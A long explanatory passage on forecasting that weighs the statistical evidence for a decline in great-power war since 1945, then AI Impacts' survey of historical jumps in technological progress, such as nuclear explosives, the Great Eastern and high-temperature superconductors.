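A forecast should weigh the damage a great war would do by the chance that one happens. For about five centuries the great powers, meaning the few strongest states of each period, fought one another roughly twice a century. Since 1945 they have almost stopped, and the nearest exception is Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought from 1950 to 1953. If the risk has fallen, forecasters have grounds for treating such wars as exceptions. But if the world has only been lucky, war is still part of the pattern, and a thirty-year forecast "assuming no major war" leaves out an event that has a nearly even chance of happening.

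### What eighty-one years can show

Bear Braumoeller, the political scientist who wrote *Only the Dead* (2019), found an average of two systemic wars a century over the past five hundred years, according to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*. That is a 2% chance in any one year. If this risk never changed and each year was independent of the others, the chance of getting through the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 without such a war was 0.98^77, or about 21%. In 2026 the run reached 81 years, which lowers the chance to 19%. Starting the count at the end of the Korean War instead raises it to 23%.

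Things with a one-in-five chance happen all the time, so luck remains a possible explanation. Researchers usually reject a hypothesis only if it gives the observed result a chance below 5%. At 2% a year that takes about 148 years, which is why Braumoeller thought the world would need 150 years without a systemic war before anyone could establish a trend. That point would come in the 2090s. But the same sum for other levels of risk shows that many of them fit the record too:

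| Chance of war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of one in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 71% |
| 2% | 19% | 45% |
| 1% | 44% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 3% |

The 81 years without a great-power war are strong evidence against a risk of 4% a year, but they don't rule out 2% or show that the risk has fallen to any particular lower figure. Such a run is about 3.4 times as probable at a risk of 0.5% a year as at 2%, so someone who thought the two equally likely in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of about 77%. A forecaster who waits for the run to meet the 5% significance threshold ignores this evidence.

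The 2% is open to dispute. In *Is War Declining* (2019), the historian Azar Gat points out that the three longest peaces between modern great powers have all come since 1815. They are the present one, the 43 years before 1914, and the 39 years from 1815 to 1854. The gaps between wars cannot average fifty years if only two have ever exceeded 39, so Gat must be counting more wars than Braumoeller did. If wars came every 25 years on average, a peace as long as the one since 1945 would have about a 4% chance of happening by luck. Gat concludes that great powers began to grow less warlike in 1815, well before nuclear weapons.

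But both earlier long peaces ended in war. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb quote the English historian Henry Buckle, who looked back in 1858 on nearly forty years of peace and thought it evident that war was steadily declining, though Europe's worst wars were still to come.

### The case for a real decline

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the period since 1945 its usual name, the "Long Peace", in 1986. He knew that it contained many civil and limited wars. What astonished him was that the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought each other despite many provocations. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, took up the idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence of most kinds has declined. The New Atlantis' *Swords into Syllogisms* lists the five historical forces to which he gives the credit:

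- *Leviathan*, a state whose police and courts discourage violence and take over the job of revenge.
- Commerce, which lets people gain more by trading with their neighbours than by robbing them.
- *Feminisation*, the growing weight that societies give to the interests and values of women.
- Cosmopolitanism, as literacy and travel lead people to see things from other people's point of view.
- The *escalator of reason*, the habit of treating violence as a problem to solve.

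These forces strengthen the mental faculties Pinker calls the better angels, which are empathy, self-control, the moral sense and reason. He told the Harvard Gazette (2011) that reason may be the most important.

Leviathan explains falling murder rates better than it explains peace between great powers, because no world police force restrains them. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* reviews the other causes that war researchers usually add: nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, international institutions, and trade. World exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014. But trade was also flourishing in 1913, the year before the First World War began, and democracy cannot explain why the Soviet Union stayed out of a war with the United States.

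Nuclear deterrence is the explanation that best fits when the peace began and which countries it covers, but deterrence works only as long as nobody makes a fatal mistake. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace after a navigation error. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. Incidents like this make it easier to believe that the peace has been lucky, although nobody has a comparable list of near misses from before 1945 to judge them against.

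Pinker's best argument is that other things changed along with the frequency of war. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Taleb, he noted that countries had almost stopped seeking or gaining territory through war. Conscription, length of military service and military spending as a share of national income had all fallen sharply, and rich countries had stopped seriously considering war against one another. He added that scholars had noticed many of these changes more than thirty years earlier, so nobody had picked them out merely to explain an unusually long run of peace. Luck alone would give no reason to expect these changes, so they are evidence for a decline, though nobody has worked out how much they should raise the odds of one.

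Pinker also wrote that the Long Peace is a fact about the past and not a prediction, so a forecaster who cites him to support a "no major war" clause is claiming more than he did.

### Why a few wars dominate the average

If ninety-nine wars kill 10,000 people each and a hundredth kills 10 million, the average is about 110,000 deaths, eleven times the number in a typical war, and the largest war accounts for about nine-tenths of the deaths. A historian who knows only fifty of the hundred wars, picked at random, has an even chance of missing the largest and estimating the average at 10,000. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when extreme events are rare but still common enough to distort averages in this way.

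Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist better known for his work on weather forecasting, discovered that the sizes of wars follow such a distribution, called a *power law*:

P(size ≥ x) is proportional to x^−(α−1)

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset estimates the power-law exponent α at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths (*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, 2019). At that value, wars ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare, so of every hundred wars that kill at least 7,000 soldiers, about thirty kill at least 70,000, nine kill 700,000 and three kill 7 million. Each tenfold step in size therefore adds about three times as many deaths as the step below it, and the total depends mainly on the largest war so far. Clauset compares this to a country with the same average height as the United States but with heights that follow a power law. One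 person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone could measure a great many of the short people and learn almost nothing about the tallest.

Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans to 2015, each with at least 3,000 dead. The median death toll was 40,000 and the mean about 1.07 million. Conflicts that killed at least 20 million people came 252 years apart on average, so a few decades without one is weak evidence that they have become rarer. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that "we cannot say" whether the world has entered a more peaceful era. They also noted that if there had been a nuclear war in 1960, we would not be having this discussion, which is the same survivorship problem as in the turkey example.

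This objection is sound against anyone who treats the quiet since 1945 as proof that the risk of war has changed, but Cirillo and Taleb went further and denied that there is any scientific basis for talking about such a change. In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) respond with the example of a coin that lands heads half the time for 500 flips and 30% of the time for the next 65. A test on all 565 flips together would probably not reject the hypothesis that the coin was fair throughout, despite the large change. Testing for a change after 1945 requires comparing the wars before and after that date, which Cirillo and Taleb did not do. Spagat and van Weezel also complained that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to let other researchers examine their data.

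### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset did make that comparison, in a test first published in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Take the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War, the collection most researchers use, and keep the year in which each began.
2. Give each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, so that a war of 1965 may receive the death toll of one fought in 1870.
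3. Repeat this many times, and see how often the invented histories contain a peace like the real one.

Clauset called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. There were nineteen large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Yet 62% of histories simulated with a constant risk of war contained a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars. Clauset estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it differed clearly from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

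The test makes luck easier to accept as an explanation in one respect, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. That is fair if people noticed the peace first and then looked for when it began, but less fair if someone predicted in 1945 that the atomic bomb would change war from then on. Clauset told Nautilus magazine that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need fewer years to detect a trend.

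His result doesn't rule out a dramatic change since 1945, although he concluded that it did. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the figures would fit equally well if wars with more than 5 million battle deaths had become almost impossible after 1945, because no later war has come near that size. For a forecaster worried about a third world war, such a change would be very dramatic.

### Looking for the turning point

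Other researchers have estimated the date of a change from the data. For each candidate year, they fit one distribution to the sizes of wars before it and another to the sizes of wars after it, then choose the year that best separates the two. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) applied this method to the same 95 wars and found that the most likely change point was 1950, after which wars tended to kill fewer soldiers. They modelled wars of all sizes, whereas earlier work had focused on the largest.

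The date of any shift towards peace is uncertain. An earlier version of the analysis, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, put the clearest change in 1965. Nils Lid Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that 1945 and the end of the Vietnam War were also possible. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. These changes go in both directions, so they do not form a smooth trend towards peace. Braumoeller also found a rise and a fall in the rate at which countries start conflicts. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he wrote that the median rate quadrupled between 1815 and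 the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half. He found no downward trend in the deadliness of wars.

The newest re-estimate, *Pi-Change* (2026), describes a method that lets researchers supply likely break dates beforehand. Given 1914 and 1939, the method found two dominant breaks in combat deaths and dropped several others that an ordinary search had found. Because the researchers supplied those dates, the result is weak support for them, and it does not settle whether the risk fell after 1945.

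Two choices explain much of the disagreement. Moving the break from 1945 to 1950 puts the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War in the violent period, and dividing deaths by world population makes older wars look larger relative to recent ones. Spagat and van Weezel did both and included civil wars, which let them reject the hypothesis of no change for many sizes of war, but they could not do so with a break in 1945. Two of the 362 wars before that break had killed as large a share of humanity as the First World War. If that frequency had continued, there was a 31% chance that none of the next 212 wars would kill that large a share.

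Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by population almost guarantees an apparent decline, since it assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The right measure depends on what is being forecast. A projection of income per person should use deaths relative to population, because a war that kills a million people disrupts a world of eight billion less than a world of one billion. To estimate the chance that any war breaks out, a forecaster should count wars.

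Better data have strengthened the case for a decline, at least in ordinary wars. The Correlates of War collection includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel, uses the newer Project Mars collection, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Up to 1950, about 1.34 began each year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. The chance of so few would be below one in 10,000 if the rate had not changed. Some of the fall may come from better military medicine, which turns deaths into injuries and can keep a war below the 500 battlefield deaths needed to enter the list.

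The evidence for a decline in war weakens as the wars get larger. If the rate of wars above the median size had not changed, the chance of seeing so few after 1950 would be a little over 3%. Ten wars killed more than 100,000 soldiers in the 151 years up to 1950, a rate that predicts four in the next 61 years, and there were four. With so few cases, the comparison could easily miss a real decline, as Spagat and colleagues stress. Still, the best evidence for a decline comes from wars that would barely change a long-range economic forecast, and the evidence is close to neutral for wars large enough to make one badly wrong.

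### The record to 2026

Most of these studies stop before 2012. *Conflict trends* (2026), by Siri Aas Rustad of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, summarises later data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, which counts conflicts every year. In 2025 there were 65 active conflicts, more than in any year since the series began in 1946, and they killed over 255,000 people. The main causes of death were Russia's war in Ukraine, the bombardment of Gaza and massacres of civilians in Sudan. Conflicts between states doubled from four to eight, including the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel, and fighting between India and Pakistan, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). NPR gives a slightly lower death toll of about 244,600, still the highest since 1994. The figures end before the United States and Israel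 went to war with Iran in February 2026.

None of this has ended the 81-year run, because no two great powers have fought each other directly. The number of conflicts is a poor guide to the risk of a huge one, since Uppsala counts any that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, and the world has far more states than it had in 1946. Conflict deaths in 2025 came to about 3 per 100,000 people, while the Second World War killed 781 soldiers per 100,000 over its whole course, or more than 100 a year.

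The record does weaken two of the arguments for a decline. Pinker had described conquest of territory as almost extinct, but it is a central aim of Russia's war in Ukraine. In about 2012 he also argued that luck was an unlikely explanation, and he named a Russian invasion of Europe as one of several implausible wars. Russia invaded Ukraine ten years later. Projections made from the trend look weaker too. *A More Peaceful World?*, from the American research organisation RAND, projected that violent conflict would return to its gradual decline over 25 years in most plausible futures. It also included a few extreme scenarios with violence close to the worst since 1945.

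The statistical evidence for fewer wars since 1950 probably still holds. Spagat and colleagues calculated that four more wars in the top quarter by size, within twenty years of 2011, would be enough to make the decline in such wars statistically insignificant. They judged that the war in Ukraine was almost certainly one of these.

### The clause in a thirty-year forecast

A forecaster who writes "assuming no major war" has to decide what counts as major. Even at the postwar rate of one war above Clauset's threshold every 12.8 years, the chance that at least one begins in the next thirty years is about 90%. A forecast for the whole world cannot sensibly assume that none will, but it may not need to, because most such wars leave world output close to its path. For a country near the fighting, assuming no major war may be the most important assumption in the forecast.

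If "major" means a war between great powers or one on the scale of the world wars, the estimates range from about one in seven to nearly one in two. Every thirty-year figure except the one from 80,000 Hours is a conversion that assumes a constant risk.

| Estimate | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two wars a century, unchanged | Great-power war within 30 years | 45% |
| Risk now a quarter of that | Great-power war within 30 years | 14% |
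| 80,000 Hours | Great-power war before 2050 | About 33% |
| Clauset | War with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, within 30 years | About 16% |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Conflict that kills at least 10 million people, within 30 years | About 20% |

If the risk of great-power war has not changed, the chance of one within thirty years is 45%, and the no-break clause fails Kuznets's test that war must be significantly less likely than continuity. If such a war lowered a country's output by a lasting 15%, as the average past disaster did, the mean forecast for year thirty should be nearly 7% lower than the forecast without war. If the risk has fallen to a quarter of its old level, the clause is reasonable for the central path, and the mean forecast should be about 2% lower. A forecaster who gives the lower risk a 77% probability, as in the calculation above, gets a 21% chance of war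 and should lower the mean forecast by about 3%.

Those adjustments depend on the 15%, which comes from wars that countries lived through and recorded. Pinker accepted that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. If the chance of war fell to a quarter of its former level and the average loss rose fivefold, the expected damage would be 25% higher, even though forecasts that left out war would come true more often.

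War deaths have a heavy tail, so the average loss depends on wars larger than any in the record, and it is very hard to know whether that average has fallen. Cirillo and Taleb found that the average toll of conflicts with over a million deaths, adjusted for population growth, is 3.95 million in their data but about 6.2 million once they allow for huge wars that have not happened yet. A forecaster can therefore give a rough chance that the assumption of no unprecedented break will fail, but has much less to go on in estimating how wrong the forecast would then be.

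## How often has a technology jumped far off its trend?

Great wars are so rare that five centuries of records leave the risk of another uncertain. Sudden leaps in technology are easier to count, because many technologies have long records and each record offers a separate chance of seeing one. The largest count is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that wanted to know whether artificial intelligence might advance in a leap. The group added cases until 2020. It collected about ninety suggestions from the public and its own reading, found usable data in 21 areas, from explosives to the price of books, and measured progress in 38 series, such as the length of the longest bridge span.

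### Measuring a jump in years

A tenfold improvement would be astonishing in bridges but ordinary in computing, so the researchers compared each jump with the past of its own series. They worked out how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, had arrived at once. Suppose a quantity rises from x₁ in year t₁ to x₂ in year t₂, and had been rising by r a year. Then

jump = (x₂ − x₁)/r − (t₂ − t₁)

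The last term subtracts the progress that people would have expected anyway in the time that passed.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* describes one such jump. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The first one, mercury, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin (about −269 °C). By 1986 the record was 35 kelvin, an average rise of about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7 raised it to 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took one, which put the record 140 years ahead of the trend.

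For a series that grows by a constant percentage, the same formula works with logarithms. If we treat the superconductor record this way, it had grown by about 2.8% a year, and the leap to 93 kelvin equals only about 34 years of progress at that rate. The researchers' straight line puts it at more than a century. They used a straight line because, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, they generally treated a series as linear unless it curved upwards, which was a reasonable choice.

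AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred *large*. Noisy or patchy data produce such jumps by accident. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic because it was much quicker than his first. AI Impacts attributed this to chance, the crew's experience, and the fact that they had a known destination the second time. To weed out such cases, a researcher made a subjective judgment about whether each jump clearly left a well-established trend, and called it *robust* if it did.

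### Ten clear jumps of more than a century

Katja Grace, one of the investigation's main authors, counted ten events that caused clear jumps of more than a hundred years and five that caused clear jumps of ten to a hundred, in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020). Another 48 events departed from the researchers' best guess at the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier record was too irregular to show that anything remarkable had happened. The article's opening gives the number of trends as 37, but its summary and the project's main page give 38.

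The 63 events produced 88 jumps, because one event can raise several series at once. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, set a record for carrying passengers and another for carrying weapons. Twenty of the 38 series had a jump of some kind, and twelve (32%) had a clear jump of more than a century.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years gained at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
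| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Largest ship | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Highest altitude of any object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
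| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The last column depends as much on how slowly a series had been changing as on the size of its jump. Before the Egyptian pyramids, the tallest known structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, or about a millimetre a year. At that pace, one extra metre equals almost nine hundred years of progress, and the Pyramid of Djoser added about fifty metres.

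The definition of the measure can matter just as much. The first telegraph cable needed 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words, while the fastest ships took more than a week. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster, so a series for the speed of long messages would have shown no jump. The researchers also found no jump in the broadest measure of communication, the capacity of a line multiplied by its length, which rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015, through the telegraph, the telephone and optical fibre.

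AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists five smaller clear jumps, which are just as mixed. They are the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), some pellets that scientists fired out of Earth's orbit (1957) and the Burj Khalifa in Dubai (2009). The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, because the record had hardly risen since the pyramids. Among freestanding structures still upright at the time, it was 54 years ahead.

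### A new source of energy

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a new physical effect causing a jump. Over about a thousand years, chemists raised the strength of explosives from roughly half that of TNT to roughly twice, or about 0.14% a year. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as strong as its own weight in TNT. At the earlier rate, going from 2 to 4,500 times the strength of TNT would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

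The researchers thought the leap in explosive power came mainly from the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. Many people credit the chain reaction instead, which starts only when enough fissile material is in one place. The need for a critical mass explains why nobody could build a very small nuclear bomb, but a bomb using nuclear energy was going to be enormously stronger for its weight anyway.

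Timing also contributed. The United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as its scientists realised it was feasible, spending about $23 billion in 2018 money. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people discovered the weapon after it was already worth building. So there was no long period when people knew the bomb was possible but could not afford it, and forecasters could not watch its cost fall.

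### Progress that could not yet count

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 without any sudden advance in aircraft. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. For sixteen years, aircraft speeds improved faster than ship speeds without affecting the Atlantic record, because no aeroplane could fly the 1,600 miles or so nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in a modified bomber, they averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and the record rose by sixteen years of aircraft improvement at once.

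Intercontinental missiles had to cause a jump for a similar reason, which takes a little physics to see. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of

v²/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To travel 1,600 miles, v must be about 5 kilometres a second, and the horizontal part of that is about 7,000 knots. A missile that can cross the Atlantic at all must therefore cross it at something like that speed, whereas a fast airliner of 1945 averaged 288 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the first such missile, the Soviet R-7 of 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots. To avoid a jump of a century, it would have had to travel below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have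 come down within 300 kilometres.

These two jumps were surprises only to someone who watched the Atlantic record alone. Grace points out that a forecaster who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the leap, since any rocket with enough range to cross the Atlantic would be fast enough to break the record. A forecaster who assumes no break in a record should therefore check whether a rival technology is improving faster and lacks only one thing it needs to qualify for that record.

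### Somebody wanted one

Some leaps happened because a person or an army wanted an extreme object more than anyone had before. The Paris Gun, which German forces used to shell Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918, sent its shells 42 kilometres up. It was a poor weapon, with small shells, a barrel that wore out quickly, and only enough accuracy to hit something the size of a city. But the army wanted to frighten Parisians, for which range mattered more than damage. Grace suggests that such a gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had thought it worth building. Missing records could explain part of the jump, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) calculates that even if altitude had risen steadily over the four years since the previous record, each of those years would still have brought more than fifty years of extra progress.

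The Great Eastern was so large mainly because of the ambition of its designer, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. At its launch in 1858 it was about six times as large by volume as any other ship. Brunel meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic. Its first American venture took in $120,000, although its owners had expected $700,000. The owners eventually sold it, and in 1866 it laid the telegraph cable for another of the ten jumps. Cable laying does not explain the jump in ship size, though, since other ships had laid the cable of 1858.

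The George Washington Bridge had better commercial reasons for a very long span, since it joins New York City to New Jersey and has become the busiest motor bridge in the world. Its engineer, Othmar Ammann, also relied on a theory that the weight of a long deck helps to keep it steady. He made the bridge about 350 times as long as its deck was thick, when the usual ratio for long suspension bridges was about 60.

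Jumps of this kind are the hardest to forecast from engineering data, because the engineering may have been ready for years. They may also be more common in measures that few people compete to improve. From 1841 to 1909, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner on the Atlantic. The record improved in small steps, with only one jump, equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. A rival who could easily have gone much faster would have done so already. AI Impacts regards this as weak evidence that neglected measures jump more often.

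### Jumps that begin a faster trend

The record temperature for superconductivity jumped with the discovery of ceramic superconductors, then kept rising faster than it had before. Physicists had understood the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. The first ceramic superconductor, discovered in 1986, went only slightly beyond that limit, but it led other researchers to try similar materials. The record jumped in 1987 with YBa2Cu3O7 and reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. It had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7, and it rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

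Grace noticed that jumps and changes in the rate of progress often coincide. Fifteen of the 38 series had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. Air speed records rose by 16 miles an hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 a year after it. Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. It is also partly mechanical, because the first result of a faster trend will usually lie above the extension of the slower one. Still, it gives forecasters a reason not to assume that the old growth rate will resume after a jump.

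Other jumps were not followed by faster progress. The missile of 1957 caused a pure level shift, since later missiles travel at about the same speed. The Great Eastern was more like a temporary shock, since the rest of the shipping industry took 41 years to build a longer ship and then kept building longer ones. After the Great Pyramid, nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. These cases look the same at the time of the jump, and the difference takes longer to show in a series of records than in a series for output, because a record never falls.

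### How the Great Eastern lost four hundred years

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) put the Great Eastern 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight. The researchers had no complete history of the world's largest ships, so they compared the Great Eastern with the largest ships of the Royal Navy. The comparison is fair because the largest ship in the world three years earlier had been only slightly bigger than the navy's largest.

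But the navy's ships had not grown exponentially. They had grown faster and faster, and a different curve fits them better:

T = 1/(c·t + d)^(1/3)

Here T is tonnage, t is the year, and c and d are constants. The cube of 1/T falls in a nearly straight line and, for the navy's ships, reaches zero in about 1869, when T becomes infinite. This curve predicts ships of every size by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 can be more than eleven years early. The Great Eastern's jump shrinks from 416 years to 11 in tonnage, and from 407 to 13 in weight. The navy's tonnage series has eleven jumps of more than ten years on the usual curves and none on this one.

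Both curves are flawed. The exponential describes the period before 1858 poorly, because it makes a long run of ordinary warships look like a series of surprises. The other curve fits that period well but predicts infinitely large ships within eleven years. The exponential's results also depend on its starting date. If we use only the navy's growth between 1804 and 1852, about 0.8% a year, the Great Eastern was a little over 200 years early.

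Nuño Sempere studied the same ship independently in *Discontinuous Progress*, using its length, and arrived at about 40 years. That is close to the time it took another ship to beat the Great Eastern's length, so it measures how early the ship was in hindsight. The 416-year figure measures how surprised a forecaster who had drawn an exponential would have been in 1858. All the estimates put the ship at least a decade ahead of its time.

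### From a count to a rate

On average, each series had a clear jump of more than a century's progress about once in a thousand years. If jumps kept occurring at that rate, a forecaster who extended a technology's trend for thirty years would have about a 3% chance of encountering one. For series with at least one such jump, the rate was twice as high and the chance about 6%. But these figures are not base rates, and their biases point in opposite directions.

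The researchers looked for series that might contain jumps, which pushes the rate up. They called their result a loose upper bound on how often similar series jump. Some of their series also overlap. The pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the fourteen clear large jumps because it counts in three separate height series.

Some series include centuries of early history with hardly any data, which lowers the average rate of jumps. Nine of the ten events happened after 1850, when records were better and technology was moving faster, and those nine caused eleven clear large jumps. If the 38 series covered a hundred years each since 1800 (a guess, since some cover much less and others more), each series would have about a 0.3% chance of a large jump per year, or about 8% over thirty years. The investigation may also have missed jumps, because it followed many series for only part of their history.

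A forecaster who picks a physical record of the kind in the table could reasonably assume a chance of several per cent that it will jump by a century's progress within thirty years. The chance does not seem to be rising, since seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused clear jumps of any size had happened by 1960.

### Stairs and random walks

Two studies that were not designed to find spectacular cases give a better idea of ordinary progress. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. They found that performance improved in irregular steps, not along the S-shaped curve that many managers expected, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Performance stood still for long periods and then leapt, and the largest leaps tended to follow the longest pauses.

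When a technology improves in steps with flat periods between them, most of the steps would not count as jumps by the AI Impacts measure. Suppose performance usually improves by 10% a year, stays flat for five years and then rises by 61% in a day. The rise brings it back to where steady growth would have put it, so the formula gives a jump of zero. A forecaster who extends the trend of such a technology will often be wrong about the next year but may still be right about the next twenty years.

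J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, who later studied wartime production, examined costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They described the cost of each of 53 technologies as a *random walk with drift*:

ln c(t) = ln c(t−1) − μ + n(t)

Each year the cost c falls by its usual proportion μ, and a random disturbance n pushes it up or down. This is the unit-root case from earlier, so every disturbance is permanent. In its simplest form, when the disturbances have a standard deviation of σ and the forecaster has m years of data, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

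σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first part comes from future disturbances, and the second from the forecaster's uncertainty about the true rate μ. For a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, with a σ of 15% and twenty years of data, the forecast for twenty years ahead is about 14% of today's cost, with roughly a two-in-three chance that the actual cost will be between 5% and 35% of today's. Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from past dates, and the size of the errors matched the formula well across very different technologies. They also allowed one year's disturbance to affect the next, which widens the ranges.

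In this example, the typical forecast error after twenty years equals about nine and a half years of progress, so costs can drift far from the trend without a sudden jump. A jump of ten years' progress in a single year would be nearly seven standard deviations, which is almost impossible under a normal distribution. Such jumps can't have happened very often in the 53 technologies, or the formula would have described the errors badly. But the formula can't show how likely a jump is in a technology that has never had one, because σ is estimated from that technology's own record.

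The model also shows why slow technologies jump so often on the AI Impacts measure. If the cost fell by only 1% a year and σ were still 15%, ten years of progress would lower it by about 10%, which is less than one ordinary disturbance. About one year in four would then have a "jump" of ten years or more by chance alone. This is presumably why so many of the 63 events failed the test of clarity, and why it would be a mistake to quote all 88 jumps as evidence that technology is unpredictable.

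### Jumps that the economy hardly noticed

Most jumps occurred in measures that are poor guides to economic value. Sixteen of the 38 series measured a single feature of a product, such as the length of a bridge or the height of a tower, and these accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six series came closer to measuring what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and they had two jumps, neither representing more than a century of progress. Only three series were meant to measure value for money. They had no jumps, though Grace warned that value for money is especially hard to measure and that some jumps might have been missed.

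The atomic bomb shows that a technology can improve sharply in one feature without a similar improvement in cost. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. An extra bomb of the Nagasaki type cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if we divide the cost of the whole wartime project among the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out casings and the other parts of a conventional bomb, but the first nuclear weapons were not obviously a cheaper way to make an explosion.

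Costs also explain the delay between the first transatlantic flight and mass air travel. Alcock and Brown crossed in 1919, but Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates mass air travel from 1945, when landplanes began to replace the flying boats that had carried a few rich and important people. In 1950, 312,000 passengers crossed by air. A forecast for the travel industry based on the speed record would have been about 25 years early.

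Some inventions changed economic life without causing a clear jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in output per worker, though the data are doubtful. American cotton production was already growing just as fast before it. After the printing press, the number of books in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, but researchers could not find a clear leap in their number or price. Penicillin was far less unpleasant than earlier treatments for syphilis, but American deaths from the disease did not drop suddenly below their trend. Mokyr's macroinventions are based on radical ideas, which need not cause a leap in any one series.

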